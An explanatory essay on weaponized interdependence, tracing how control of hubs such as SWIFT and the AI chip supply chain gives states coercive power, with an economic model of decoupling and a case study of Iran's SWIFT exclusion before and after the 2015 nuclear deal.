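# Weaponized interdependence and the backlash it provokes in target states

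## How control of a network hub gives a state power over others

Weaponized interdependence is the use of control over a hub in an economic network to gather information on other states or to deny them access. A hub is a firm, institution or facility through which a large share of a network's exchanges must pass, such as the messaging service that nearly all international banks use, or the only company that makes a machine every advanced chip factory needs. A state with legal or physical authority over a hub is a hub state. A state that it coerces through the hub, or that expects such coercion, is a target state. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman 2019) named the practice and gave the explanation that later work has built on.

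States that control a hub might also use it to keep others in a treaty on artificial intelligence. Training and running the most capable AI models takes compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them, whether owned or rented. A handful of states have authority over the firms that supply it. If those states joined others in a treaty limiting how anyone develops AI, and members had access to compute only while they stayed in, the threat of losing that access might hold them in the treaty for years, or it might push them to build their own supply and then leave.

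Leaving a treaty is often lawful. Many treaties let a member withdraw by giving notice and waiting out a set period, after which it has no further obligations. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for instance, lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. When withdrawal is lawful, a government considering it has to weigh what it would lose over the years until it had replaced the treaty's benefits. A member that already has another source of compute would lose little.

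### Why networks grow hubs

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose work on interdependence shaped the field, granted that the United States looked like the hub of many global networks, but they expected other hubs to share the role and the imbalance to shrink with time. Farrell and Newman expected the opposite, based on network theory. A network consists of nodes (banks, servers, firms) and the ties between them, and a node's degree is the number of ties it has. In most large networks, some nodes have far more ties than others.

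Hubs can form without anyone planning them. One cause is preferential attachment, in which a newcomer is more likely to connect to a node that already has many ties. In the simplest version, the chance rises in proportion to the node's existing ties, so a bank with twenty correspondents gains new ones twice as fast as a bank with ten, and the gap between them widens. Network effects also favor large nodes, since a service that links its users to one another is worth more to each of them as more people use it. Central nodes also benefit from learning by doing, because they see more of the network's activity and others connect to them to share in what they know.

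Once a hub exists, its users find it hard to leave. A rival service has to be good and also has to persuade many users to move at about the same time, because a bank that moves alone loses its connection to the banks that stayed. Farrell and Newman limit this claim to the short and medium term and allow that such networks can change over longer periods. That limit matters a good deal for a treaty that would have to last for decades.

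### The growth of SWIFT

Their main example is the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, or SWIFT, which moves no money itself but carries the standardised messages banks use to instruct one another to pay. Until the 1970s banks sent these instructions by public telegram and telex, which were slow and insecure. First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, then built its own messaging system and hoped to sell it to other banks, but its competitors worried about becoming dependent on it. In 1973, a group of 239 banks from 15 countries founded SWIFT as a cooperative and put its headquarters near Brussels, which spared them a choice between New York and London. SWIFT therefore began as what would now count as a substitute network, built by its members to avoid somebody else's hub.

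Its growth was slow to start and then enormous:

| Year | Institutions | Countries and territories | Messages in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 518 | 22 | 3.4 million |
| 1987 | 2,360 | 64 | 222 million |
| 1997 | 6,176 | 164 | 812 million |
| 2007 | 8,332 | 208 | 3.5 billion |
| 2016 | about 11,000 | more than 200 | more than 6.5 billion |
| 2024 | more than 11,500 | 224 | more than 13.4 billion |

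The figures up to 2007 come from Scott and Zachariadis (2014), in *The Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication (SWIFT)*, a history of the organisation. Those for 2016 come from Farrell and Newman, and those for 2024 from a letter to shareholders by Swift's chief executive. (Farrell and Newman give about 3,000 messages for 1977, apparently because the table behind the number counts in thousands. Swift's own history, with 10 million messages in under a year of operation, fits the larger figure.)

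According to Scott and Zachariadis, SWIFT's founders did not consider network effects, and one participant in the original scoping study predicted that traffic would never exceed 300,000 messages a day. By 2013 it was near 20 million. A competition case helped widen the network. After SWIFT refused membership to the French post office, La Poste, on the ground that it was not a regular bank, the European Commission found in 1997 that SWIFT held a monopoly position and had applied its admission rules unfairly. SWIFT promised to admit more kinds of institution, which left more institutions dependent on it.

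### Watching and cutting off

Control of a hub gives a state two kinds of power. The first is what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, the state's ability to see what passes through the hub. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could observe every inmate. The second is the chokepoint effect, the state's ability to cut others off from the hub or penalise their use of it.

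SWIFT's managers anticipated the first of these. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering, asked SWIFT to help trace criminal payments. Leonard Schrank, then the chief executive, later recalled that this was when they "first began to think the unthinkable", that governments might want the data. SWIFT refused, arguing that it was a carrier, much like a telephone company, and that investigators should go to the banks. It held that position until the US Treasury issued subpoenas after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Refusing was then very hard because SWIFT kept a duplicate of its records at a data centre in Virginia. SWIFT complied, but its lawyers negotiated limits. The Treasury had to make targeted requests, for counter-terrorism only, and submit to an audit.

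European members learned of the arrangement from the press in June 2006. A Belgian regulator concluded that September that SWIFT had not fully complied with data protection law, though it reversed much of that finding two years later. SWIFT meanwhile split its system into zones, so that by January 2010 messages between European banks no longer entered American jurisdiction. The Treasury still received European data under an agreement between the European Union and the United States, in force from August 2010, with the EU's police agency, Europol, reviewing the transfers. Farrell and Newman argue that the dominant coalition in EU politics quietly approved of the surveillance so long as the Americans shared what they found. This small episode shows allies accepting exposure to a hub state once they had a share of the benefit and some say over the terms.

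SWIFT first served as a chokepoint in March 2012, when EU law obliged it to disconnect listed Iranian banks.

### What a state needs in order to use a hub

According to Farrell and Newman, a state can use a network hub to gain power over others only if it has physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions, meaning laws and agencies, that can make the hub's operators act.

The EU had jurisdiction over SWIFT, but its institutions were too weak to make full use of it. It had no equivalent of the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which administers American sanctions, and it managed to order cut-offs from SWIFT only when its member states agreed unanimously, with prodding from Washington. The United States had the agencies, but it would have struggled to act against concerted European opposition because SWIFT is based mainly in Europe. When jurisdiction over hubs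 is divided like this, the hub states have to work together.

The United States had extensive jurisdiction over the internet. Farrell and Newman cite an estimate that 70 per cent of the world's web traffic passed through Northern Virginia. American intelligence agencies exploited this heavily after 2001, partly through a programme called PRISM, under which the government could compel technology companies to hand over records on foreigners. Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency, said, "This is a home game for us." Yet Washington had no legal means of ordering those companies to cut other countries off, and several administrations also believed that an open internet served American interests. The United States therefore had a panopticon, which let it gather information from the network, but no chokepoint with which to deny others access. Farrell and Newman offer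 the two cases as a plausibility check, which is fair because both have the United States at the centre and two cases cannot show how often the pattern holds.

### How this differs from ordinary economic pressure

Control of a network hub gives a state power over transactions in which it takes no part, such as a payment between banks in two other countries. Older forms of economic pressure, such as closing a large market to foreign firms or withholding a good that a customer cannot get elsewhere, work only through the coercing state's own trade. Farrell and Newman argue that if the United States and the EU had been able to close only their own markets, their adversaries could have found other financial partners.

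Drezner, in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (2021), adds that a country has more ways to escape dependence on a single partner than dependence on a whole network. Rival networks are extremely difficult to build from scratch. A hub state can therefore act without first gathering a coalition, and can worry less that a third country will rescue the target. Drezner is much more sceptical about results. He argues that control of a hub makes attempts at coercion more likely but does not guarantee success, and that many have failed because the targets saw them coming and took precautions.

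The theory should not apply to every market. Oil is the standard exception, because the world market has enough sellers that a buyer refused by one can go to another, so nobody controls a single point through which the oil must pass. States that trade little are also harder to coerce. Drezner notes a low rate of success in energy and transport generally, and he suggests this is because governments run many of these networks openly and other states are wary of joining them. Hubs that private firms built for profit caused no such alarm. He thinks a hub may even need a period in which nobody regards it as a weapon, since that is when users let their dependence grow. An AI treaty that made access to compute conditional on membership would have no such period, because the threat would be written into its text.

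### How target states respond

Farrell and Newman expected hub states to meet resistance. States that have suffered coercion, or fear it, may isolate themselves from the network, try to turn its effects back on the hub state, or try to reshape it so that they are less exposed and others more so. States stay locked in only as long as the benefits of staying outweigh the drawbacks, and each coercive use of the hub adds to the drawbacks. Farrell and Newman declined to predict which strategy a given state would choose, but they saw a greater danger to American power from allies, above all in Western Europe, than from Russia or China. These allies control, or could control, important hubs themselves and could credibly set up alternatives. In 2019 they still gained more from American dominance than they suffered from it.

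Turner Ruggi, then an Oxford undergraduate, later sorted the possible responses into four types in an essay that won the 2023 Trench Gascoigne prize.

| Response | What the target state does | Illustrations |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | Strikes back at the hub state, often through a chokepoint of its own | China's limits on gallium and germanium exports after American chip controls; Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor after the American oil embargo |
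| Reconstruction | Regains access by smuggling, by giving in, or by seizing the hub | Shell companies that hide the real buyer; a hypothetical Chinese seizure of Taiwan's chip plants |
| Transition | Moves to another supplier, or creates one | Huawei's rise as an alternative to American telecoms firms |
| Destruction | Damages the network itself | North Korean hacking of financial systems |

Retaliation is usually open only to strong states, though Ruggi cites work by the political scientist Victor Cha on how weaker ones could pool their leverage. Ruggi considers transition the most potent response in the long run, but a slow one because of network effects. The Chinese and Russian alternatives to SWIFT, for example, had struggled to win users. The scheme is awkward to apply to treaties because it classes both giving in and smuggling as reconstruction. Both restore access, but a hub state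 would count the first as a success and the second as a failure. The illustrations also don't show how often states choose each response. For an AI treaty, the balance between giving in and transition matters most, because a member that gives in stays, while one that completes a transition can leave with little loss.

### The supply chain for AI compute

An AI chip passes through several firms before anyone can train a model on it. A designer, most often the American company Nvidia, lays out the circuits using specialised software. A contract manufacturer, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, then prints them onto silicon wafers. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. The manufacturer then joins the processor to stacks of very fast memory, a step called advanced packaging. Companies install the finished chips in data centres and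 either use them or rent them out as cloud computing.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities also use, to measure how concentrated these layers are. The index is the sum of the squares of firms' market shares, multiplied by 10,000. A market with one firm scores 10,000, and one split equally between two firms scores 5,000. American agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

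| Layer | Leading share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 |
| AI chip design | about 86% (one firm) | not available |
| Leading-edge fabrication | 92% (Taiwan) | not available |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top firm of three) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Cloud rental | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 |

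The figure for Taiwan's share of fabrication comes from a 2021 study, and the share may have changed since. Coercion depends on concentration by jurisdiction, but the index measures concentration by firm. Cloud rental therefore looks almost competitive on the index, even though the three largest providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are all American.

Akimitsu also shows why cutting off an input matters more than raising its price. The percentage change in a product's unit cost equals the percentage change in an input's price multiplied by that input's share of the cost. If an input makes up a thousandth of a chip's cost, a 10 per cent rise in its price raises the chip's cost by 0.01 per cent, but without the input the chip cannot be made.

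Some of these layers became hubs for different reasons than SWIFT did. ASML is a hub because nobody else can make its machine, and its customers gain little from other companies also buying from it. To replace ASML, a state would have to solve an engineering problem, but it would not have to persuade thousands of banks to switch together, as it would with SWIFT. Drezner's remark that technologies with massive fixed costs are harder to disrupt suggests that this could also take a long time, but money and determination help more here than they do against a network effect.

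Jurisdiction over the chip supply chain is divided, as it was over SWIFT. The United States has the leading chip designer and the big cloud providers, Taiwan most of the advanced fabrication and packaging, the Netherlands the lithography machines, and South Korea two of the three memory makers. Cutting off supply takes fewer of these states than guaranteeing it. Taiwan's refusal alone would stop most leading-edge production, while a promise of steady supply to a treaty's members would need all four to cooperate. The effect of a cut-off would also depend on how a member gets its compute. A rented service stops when the provider closes the account, much as a bank loses SWIFT as soon as it is disconnected, but chips that a state has already bought and installed keep working.

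## Why threatened states build alternatives: an economic model

Farrell and Newman expected target states to resist coercion, but they did not predict how. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) built a mathematical model in which governments anticipate coercion and prepare for it. How they prepare depends on the fact that, in the model, a target state that gives in keeps no more than it could have had by refusing.

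### The order of moves

The basic version of the model has one hub state, which the three economists call a hegemon, and many identical foreign countries. The hub state sells a financial service, such as payments, to banks everywhere. Each foreign country also has a home service that only its own banks can use. Banks can combine the two services, which are imperfect substitutes. The hub state's service becomes more productive as banks in all countries use it more, and a home service becomes more productive as domestic banks use it more.

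Each government first sets taxes or subsidies that raise or lower the price its own banks pay for the hub state's service or the home service, and it cannot change them later. The hub state then makes every foreign bank a take-it-or-leave-it offer that requires a payment, a change in how much of each service the bank uses, or both. The payment can represent any burden, including a political concession. A bank that refuses loses the hub state's service. Once the banks have accepted or refused, business goes ahead.

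A bank facing this offer compares two values. Its inside option, V, is what it earns with access to the hub state's service, before it pays anything. Its outside option, V°, is what it earns if it refuses and makes do with the home service. If the payment is T, the bank accepts only when

V − T ≥ V°

Economists call this a participation constraint. The most the hub state can demand is V − V°, and that gap is its power over the bank. Since a smaller demand would gain it less, the hub state demands the whole gap, and the bank ends up with V°.

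The hub state can widen the gap in two ways. It encourages banks to use more of its own service, as a planner acting for the whole world would, since each new user benefits the others. Unlike that planner, it also discourages banks from using their home services, so that a bank that refuses has less to fall back on. Clayton and colleagues call the result hyper-globalisation, because the world relies on the hub state's service more than is efficient.

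### Why the target state decouples

Because the hub state takes the whole gap, a government that wants its banks to prosper gains nothing from a larger inside option. It should raise V°, the only part its banks will keep. V° depends on the quality of the home service, which improves as domestic banks use it more. Since every transaction through the hub state's service is one the home service loses, each government in the basic model bans the hub state's service and subsidises its own.

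The subsidy is ξ/(1 + ξ) of the home service's price, where ξ measures how strongly use improves the service. If ξ is 0.25, the subsidy is 20 per cent. A government would choose the same subsidy in a world without coercion, because individual banks ignore the benefit their use brings to other banks. Only the ban is anti-coercion policy, meaning a measure a state adopts in advance to make itself harder to coerce.

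Some invented numbers show the trade-off for one country's banks:

| Situation | Earnings with access | Earnings without access | Banks keep | Hub state takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coercion | 100 | 70 | 100 | 0 |
| Coercion, no preparation | 100 | 70 | 70 | 30 |
| Coercion, home service partly built up | 95 | 80 | 80 | 15 |
| Full decoupling | access banned | 85 | 85 | 0 |

Preparing shrinks the total from 100 to 95 and then to 85, although the banks' own share rises at each step. The government acts sensibly given what it expects the hub state to do, but its country still ends up with 85 instead of 100. All the target states are worse off than they would be without coercion, and the hub state collects nothing because it has nobody left to threaten.

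When one country protects itself by leaving the hub state's service, the service loses users and becomes less productive everywhere, which pushes the remaining countries towards their own home services. Clayton and colleagues call this a fragmentation doom loop. Each government ignores the harm its exit does to other countries, so governments together decouple further than they would if they decided jointly.

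The paper describes complete decoupling as an extreme result, which follows from the assumption that the hub state takes all of the gain from access. In the paper's general model, which has many goods and changing prices, states move away from what the hub state controls without necessarily cutting it off. If a government's policy can neither change prices nor improve an alternative, its best policy is to do nothing, even though the hub state will still take the gain from access. Industries with large economies of scale are therefore the natural place for anti-coercion policy.

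In an appendix, the hub state demands a political act from foreign governments, such as a vote at the United Nations, rather than money. Each country again gives up the production that depends on the hub state's input. If the act benefits the hub state more than it harms the target, the hub state will even sell the input below cost to deepen the dependence.

### A hub state that limits itself

A hub state facing full decoupling has an incentive to promise restraint. Suppose it commits, before the other governments set policy, to take no more than a fixed fraction of what banks earn with access. In the invented example, a limit of 10 per cent would leave the banks with 90, more than the 85 they get by decoupling. The hub state would receive 10 instead of nothing. If it took more than 15 per cent, the banks would earn more by decoupling.

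Clayton and colleagues prove a general version of this. For a small enough fraction, banks use the two services exactly as they would in a world without coercion, and both sides do better than under full decoupling. The promise also makes the hub state's income rise with the banks' earnings, so the hub state no longer gains by weakening the home service. The proof requires that access be worth more to a bank than refusal even before any payment. This holds, for instance, when the hub state's service is productive enough for its price compared with the home service. A target state that already has a nearly equal alternative may not meet this condition.

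They apply this reasoning to institutions such as the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization. A powerful state can benefit from rules that bind only itself, because such rules keep other states dependent on it. They suggest that the recent rise in economic threats may partly reflect a weaker commitment to such rules under Xi Jinping and Donald Trump.

The promise is hard to trust because the hub state moves after the other governments have fixed their policies, when breaking it would bring the hub state 30 instead of 10. Clayton and colleagues assume that the promise holds and do not model what would enforce it. If a government doubts the promise, its best reply is to decouple, as in the earlier game. Any treaty that relied on this result would need a way to make the hub state's restraint credible.

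### Why the last few per cent matter most

How much power a hub state has depends on how well its customers can replace what it sells. Economists often describe this with a constant elasticity of substitution, a number s that measures how readily buyers switch between suppliers. A high s means that suppliers are nearly interchangeable. When s is above 1, a buyer who loses suppliers that made up a share w of its spending sees its unit cost multiplied by

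(1 − w)^(−1/(s − 1))

The formula comes from how a buyer's unit cost depends on its suppliers. Each supplier adds a term proportional to its share of spending to a sum, and unit cost is that sum raised to the power −1/(s − 1). Removing suppliers with a combined share w leaves 1 − w of the sum.

With s = 5, losing half of one's supply raises cost by about 19 per cent. Losing 85 per cent raises it by 61 per cent, and losing 95 per cent by 111 per cent. Going from 50 to 60 per cent adds only about 7 per cent of the original cost, while going from 85 to 95 per cent adds about 51. The elasticities that Clayton and colleagues use, 6 for goods and 1.78 for finance, give a similar curve for goods and a far steeper one for finance:

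| Share of spending lost | Cost multiple, s = 5 | Goods, s = 6 | Finance, s = 1.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.15 | 2.4 |
| 85% | 1.61 | 1.46 | 11 |
| 95% | 2.11 | 1.82 | 47 |

These multiples apply only to the basket of foreign suppliers, and a firm cut off from abroad can turn to domestic ones. The full measure of power allows for this:

power = β/(1 − β) × the sum over sectors of Ω × 1/(1 − h) × log[1 − F + F(1 − w)^((h − 1)/(s − 1))]

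Here Ω is the sector's share of a country's spending, F is the foreign share of spending in that sector, and w is the hub state's share of the foreign part. The elasticity between home and foreign supply, h, is half of s, so a domestic supplier replaces foreign supply less well than another foreign supplier would. If F is 1, everything after Ω reduces to the logarithm of the simple cost multiple, so the two formulas agree. β, which governs returns to scale, is set at 0.8. The first factor is then 4 and profits are a fifth of revenue, so a modest rise in costs cuts profits sharply. If a hub state withheld 85 per cent of a country's foreign goods, and foreign goods were 21 per cent of its spending on goods, the cost of the foreign basket would rise by 46 per cent and the cost of goods overall by only about 6 per cent, but profits would still fall by about a fifth.

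A target state can gain a great deal of security by moving a small part of its spending away from a supplier that controls nearly all of the market. Clayton and colleagues argue that a small or medium-sized economy can withstand much of the pressure if another provider has a tenth of the market. The new provider does not gain the power that the hub state loses, because a supplier with a 10 per cent share has little power.

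The argument is weaker for large buyers because the calculation holds prices constant, so the remaining suppliers can serve a firm that has been cut off without charging more. That is reasonable if the customer is small. But a large country that lost access to advanced chips could not expect a supplier with a tenth of world capacity to fill the gap at the old price, so that supplier would protect it far less than the formula implies.

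### How much power the United States and China have

Clayton and colleagues applied the measure to 2019 trade data. They express power as lost profits in log points, which are close to percentages when small (34 log points is a fall of about 29 per cent). They also estimated the power of an American coalition that includes the euro area, Japan, Britain, South Korea and Taiwan. The figures in brackets are the part that comes from finance.

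| Target | United States alone | American coalition | China alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 13.8 (3.8) | 25.7 (8.2) | 2.9 (0.1) |
| Singapore | 6.2 (2.1) | 34.0 (13.6) | 7.8 (3.1) |
| United Arab Emirates | 6.5 (4.6) | 37.2 (26.6) | 4.9 (1.1) |
| Vietnam | 1.4 (0.3) | 12.0 (1.4) | 6.8 (0.1) |
| Russia | 0.8 (0.3) | 7.9 (1.9) | 1.8 (0.1) |
| China | 0.6 (0.2) | 4.2 (0.6) | – |
| United States | – | – | 1.0 (0.1) |

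Chinese power comes almost entirely from manufactured goods, with Singapore the main exception. The coalition of the United States and its allies gets much more power from finance than finance's share of spending would suggest. On average, countries devote only 5 per cent of their spending to financial services and import 17 per cent of those services, but the coalition supplies 78 per cent of these imports, compared with 54 per cent of imported goods and other services. With these averages, the formula gives the coalition about 18 log points of power, 7 of them from finance.

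Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger called finance the key source of American power in *A theory of economic coercion and fragmentation* (2024), an earlier version of the paper. The 2026 version calls it an important source, which fits the estimates better. When the United States acts alone, finance accounts for more than half of its power over only 4 of the 36 countries listed. Whether allies take part also matters more than which sector is used. Without allies, the United States could impose only small losses on most countries outside its neighbourhood.

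The estimates for finance depend heavily on the elasticity, and economists disagree about its value. Raising it from 1.78 to 3 in the averaged example cuts the coalition's financial power from about 7 log points to about 2. The trade data are also poor. In the preferred series, the coalition's share of Russia's imported financial services fell from about 93 per cent before 2014 to about 84 per cent, and its estimated financial power over Russia roughly halved. Under the formula, the fall in share alone would reduce that power by only about a third, but Russia was also spending less on foreign financial services. In another data set, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, the coalition's share barely changed.

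Broad sectors can hide the most dangerous dependencies. The 4.2 log points for China come from treating all goods and non-financial services as one bundle, so they are little help in estimating the effect of losing a particular chip or machine. Using 45 sectors instead gave broadly similar results, but advanced chips are only part of one sector.

### Time, rivals and resentment

The power measure describes the medium run, when firms have had time to rearrange their purchases after losing access but the country has not had time to build a new industry. Losses may be larger at first. Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, simulated what would happen if each pair of 80 economies stopped trading while prices stayed fixed and firms could only partly replace lost partners. Mexico would lose about a tenth of its economic activity if it stopped trading with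 the United States. The 13.8 log points that Clayton and colleagues estimate for Mexico amount to less than 3 per cent of national income, since they count only profits. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the simulation also cuts off Mexico's sales to the United States, but one would expect the short-run loss to be larger.

A target's losses should also shrink over time as it builds what it lacks. The model leaves this out because its governments can prepare only before a threat arrives. Clayton and colleagues list the time needed to build alternatives as a topic for future work.

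Carrying out the threat costs the hub state nothing in the basic model, because it punishes one tiny bank at a time, but cutting off a whole country would hurt the hub state too. Bhattathiripad and Veetil calculated both sides' losses and found that the stronger country in the median pair inflicts more than four times the loss it bears. The United States would lose about 1 per cent or less of its activity in a break with Mexico or Canada. The ratio favours the United States, but it might not want to bear even that loss over a minor dispute.

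The model also has only one hub state, so a target cannot play two hubs against each other, and no second power can shelter it or retaliate on its behalf. Clayton and colleagues leave competition between hegemons to other work. The governments in the model care about income and may have political aims, but they do not resent being coerced or mind losing status. A government that did would build alternatives beyond the point where they paid for themselves, and might refuse a demand that satisfies the participation constraint.

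### Pressing firms or pressing governments

The United States could stop ASML's sales of lithography machines to China by threatening either the company or the Dutch government. In *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) ask which threat works better. In their example, the hub state wants another country to stop using a rival's technology that becomes more useful as more firms adopt it, such as telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei.

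Suppose each firm in one industry earns 30 from the hub state's input and uses nothing else. Each firm in a second industry earns 10 from the input and 40 from the rival technology, but the 40 falls to 20 if the industry stops using the technology at full scale. If the hub state threatens to cut off the second industry's firms one by one, a firm that refuses to comply loses the input and earns only 20 from the technology, because the others have already cut back. A firm that keeps the input and halves its use of the technology also earns 20, 10 from each, so the hub state can get each firm to make that cut. If all the firms refused together, each would earn 40.

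A government would see this and count the full 40 as the reward for refusing. But a threat against the government puts both industries' earnings from the input at stake, 30 plus 10, which is just enough to make it give up the technology altogether. The hub state can then no longer extract the first industry's 30 as a payment. Pressing the government is therefore better for the hub state when the hub state cares a lot about the rival technology and has power mostly over industries that do not use it, while pressing firms is better when the technology depends heavily on wide adoption.

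The follow-up assumes that the government makes no preparations while its firms come under pressure, so it does not combine this choice with the decoupling in the earlier paper. Clayton and colleagues suggest that the result can also be read with individual European countries in place of the firms and the European Union in place of the government. A hub state that pressed the countries separately could rely on each one to ignore how its concession affected the others. Bargaining as a bloc would remove that weakness, but it would also let the hub state use its power over one member to win a concession from another.

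## Iran: financial exclusion before and after the 2015 nuclear deal

Iran is a test of whether control of a financial hub can produce an agreement and then sustain it. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief that included reconnecting its banks to SWIFT. In 2018 the United States left the agreement and shut Iran out again, although Iran had kept to the limits.

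### How Iranian banks lost SWIFT

The campaign against Iran's use of SWIFT began outside government. In the 2000s a group of prominent Americans led by the diplomats Richard Holbrooke and Dennis Ross started United Against Nuclear Iran, which pressed for tougher measures. SWIFT's report for 2010 counted 19 Iranian banks and 25 other Iranian institutions among its users. In January 2012 the group wrote to SWIFT, accusing it of helping Iran to finance a nuclear weapons programme. Three days later, as Farrell and Newman recount, the Senate Banking Committee adopted language that would have let the American government sanction SWIFT.

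SWIFT is subject to Belgian law, so the order to disconnect Iranian banks had to come from Europe. On 15 March 2012 the Council of the EU's *Council Decision 2012/152/CFSP* (2012) barred companies from supplying financial messaging services to Iranian banks already on the EU's sanctions list. SWIFT disconnected about 30 banks two days later, according to DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012). The head of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington group that favours tough sanctions, said in a press release (FDD, 2012) that SWIFT had expelled a country for the first time in its history. This was a slight overstatement, because banks the EU had not listed stayed connected.

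The EU had worries of its own about Iran's programme. It supplied the legal order, and the United States supplied much of the pressure.

### What exclusion cost

Iranian banks without SWIFT access sent payment instructions by telex and worked through money changers abroad, and Iran took some of its earnings in gold bought in Turkey. These methods were slow and expensive, and most large foreign banks avoided them.

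The effect of the SWIFT ban is hard to isolate because two other measures came at about the same time. A US law of December 2011 threatened to cut foreign banks off from their US accounts if they handled oil payments through Iran's central bank, unless their country was reducing its purchases of Iranian oil. The EU then stopped buying Iranian oil in July 2012. The US Energy Information Administration estimates that Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013. The EU had been buying roughly 600,000 barrels a day, so more than half of the fall came from buyers elsewhere, mostly in Asia, whose banks risked losing their US accounts.

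The US Treasury calculated in 2015 that Iran's economy had shrunk by 9 per cent in the two years to March 2014, and that it was 15 to 20 per cent smaller than it would have been on its earlier growth path. The second figure assumes that this growth would have continued, and the Treasury had an interest in presenting its sanctions as effective. Iran's government also caused some of the country's economic problems. Inflation was already high before the ban, partly because the government had cut energy subsidies and given households cash instead.

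### How far sanctions explain the deal

Sanctions relief became Iran's central demand. Its foreign minister, Javad Zarif, said in July 2015 that the deal would be "made or broken" by whether the United States wanted to lift the sanctions or keep them. Farrell and Newman consider restored access to SWIFT a key part of the final deal.

The timing suggests that sanctions mattered. Hassan Rouhani won the presidency in June 2013 after promising to repair the economy through a nuclear settlement, and five months later his government signed an interim agreement. Iran froze its most sensitive nuclear work and in return received $4.2 billion of its own blocked oil money in instalments.

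Other facts fit less well with the view that sanctions produced the deal. When the Security Council ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment in 2006, Iran had a few hundred centrifuges for enrichment. By late 2013, after seven years of mounting sanctions, it had installed about 19,000. In 2005, under much lighter pressure, Iran had offered to cap enrichment, but Western governments wanted it to have no enrichment at all. By 2013 the United States was willing to accept some enrichment on Iranian soil. American and Iranian officials had already met secretly in Oman in 2012, before Rouhani's election.

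Sanctions probably led Iran to accept tighter limits and closer inspection, and to accept them sooner, than it otherwise would have. They didn't stop enrichment, which was the Security Council's purpose in imposing them. The agreement required a concession from the hub state as well as pressure on Iran.

### What the relief delivered

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, agreed in July 2015, barred Iran for 15 years from enriching uranium beyond 3.67 per cent, which is enough for power reactors, while weapons need about 90 per cent. For the same period, Iran could hold no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride (202.8 kilograms of uranium). Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched material to Russia and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. In January 2016 the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, confirmed that Iran had taken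 the required steps. The EU lifted its ban the same day, and most of the excluded banks returned to SWIFT.

Oil exports recovered to more than 2 million barrels a day within about a year, but banking did not recover. The United States had kept its domestic sanctions, which stopped Iranian payments from passing through New York in dollars, and the big European banks avoided Iranian business. One of them, BNP Paribas, had paid nearly $9 billion in 2014 for breaking American sanctions on Iran, Sudan and Cuba. Iranian banks could now send SWIFT messages, but foreign banks were free to refuse their business. In April 2016 the governor of Iran's central bank said that his country had gained almost nothing from the deal.

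### The second exclusion

Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement on 8 May 2018. He objected that its limits would expire and that it left out Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups. The Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) notes that he withdrew despite Iran's compliance, which the IAEA had repeatedly confirmed. American sanctions returned in two stages, in August and November.

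The EU opposed the sanctions that the United States reimposed in 2018 and ordered European companies not to comply. SWIFT nevertheless cut off the main Iranian banks that November, under threat of American sanctions, and said it was protecting the stability of the financial system. Farrell and Newman thought that concerted European opposition might have defeated such a move in 2012. European opposition failed in 2018 because neither SWIFT nor the banks that own it could risk losing the American market. Cutting off the banks had required both the EU and the United States in 2012, but American pressure alone was enough in 2018.

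During the second exclusion, Iran's oil exports fell further than in 2012, at times below half a million barrels a day, and its economy shrank again. Similar pressure had produced an agreement in 2015, but this time Iran signed nothing. The Trump administration was demanding an end to all enrichment, among other things, and Iran had just seen how briefly American relief lasted.

### Iran's breaches

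Iran stayed within the limits for a year while it asked the Europeans to make up for the lost trade. On 8 May 2019, the anniversary of the American withdrawal, it announced that it would abandon the limits in stages, with 60 days between the first few to give Europe time to respond.

| Date | Iran's step |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Passed the 300-kilogram limit and began enriching to 4.5% |
| September 2019 | Dropped the limits on developing better centrifuges |
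| November 2019 | Resumed enrichment at Fordow, an underground plant |
| January 2020 | Announced that it would observe no limit on centrifuge numbers |
| January 2021 | Began enriching to 20% |
| February 2021 | Ended the additional inspections it had accepted under the deal |
| April 2021 | Began enriching to 60% |

The IAEA's quarterly reports show how the stockpile grew, in kilograms of uranium:

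| Report | All enriched uranium | Enriched to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in the deal | 202.8 | 0 |
| November 2019 | 372.3 | 0 |
| November 2020 | 2,442.9 | 0 |
| November 2021 | 2,489.7 | 17.7 |
| November 2022 | 3,673.7 | 62.3 |
| November 2023 | 4,486.8 | 128.3 |
| November 2024 | 6,604.4 | 182.3 |
| Estimate for 13 June 2025 | 9,874.9 | 440.9 |

Enriching uranium to 60 per cent takes almost all the work needed to make it weapons-grade. By the IAEA's yardstick, about 42 kilograms at that level would be enough for one bomb if enriched further, so the last amount in the table would be enough for about ten.

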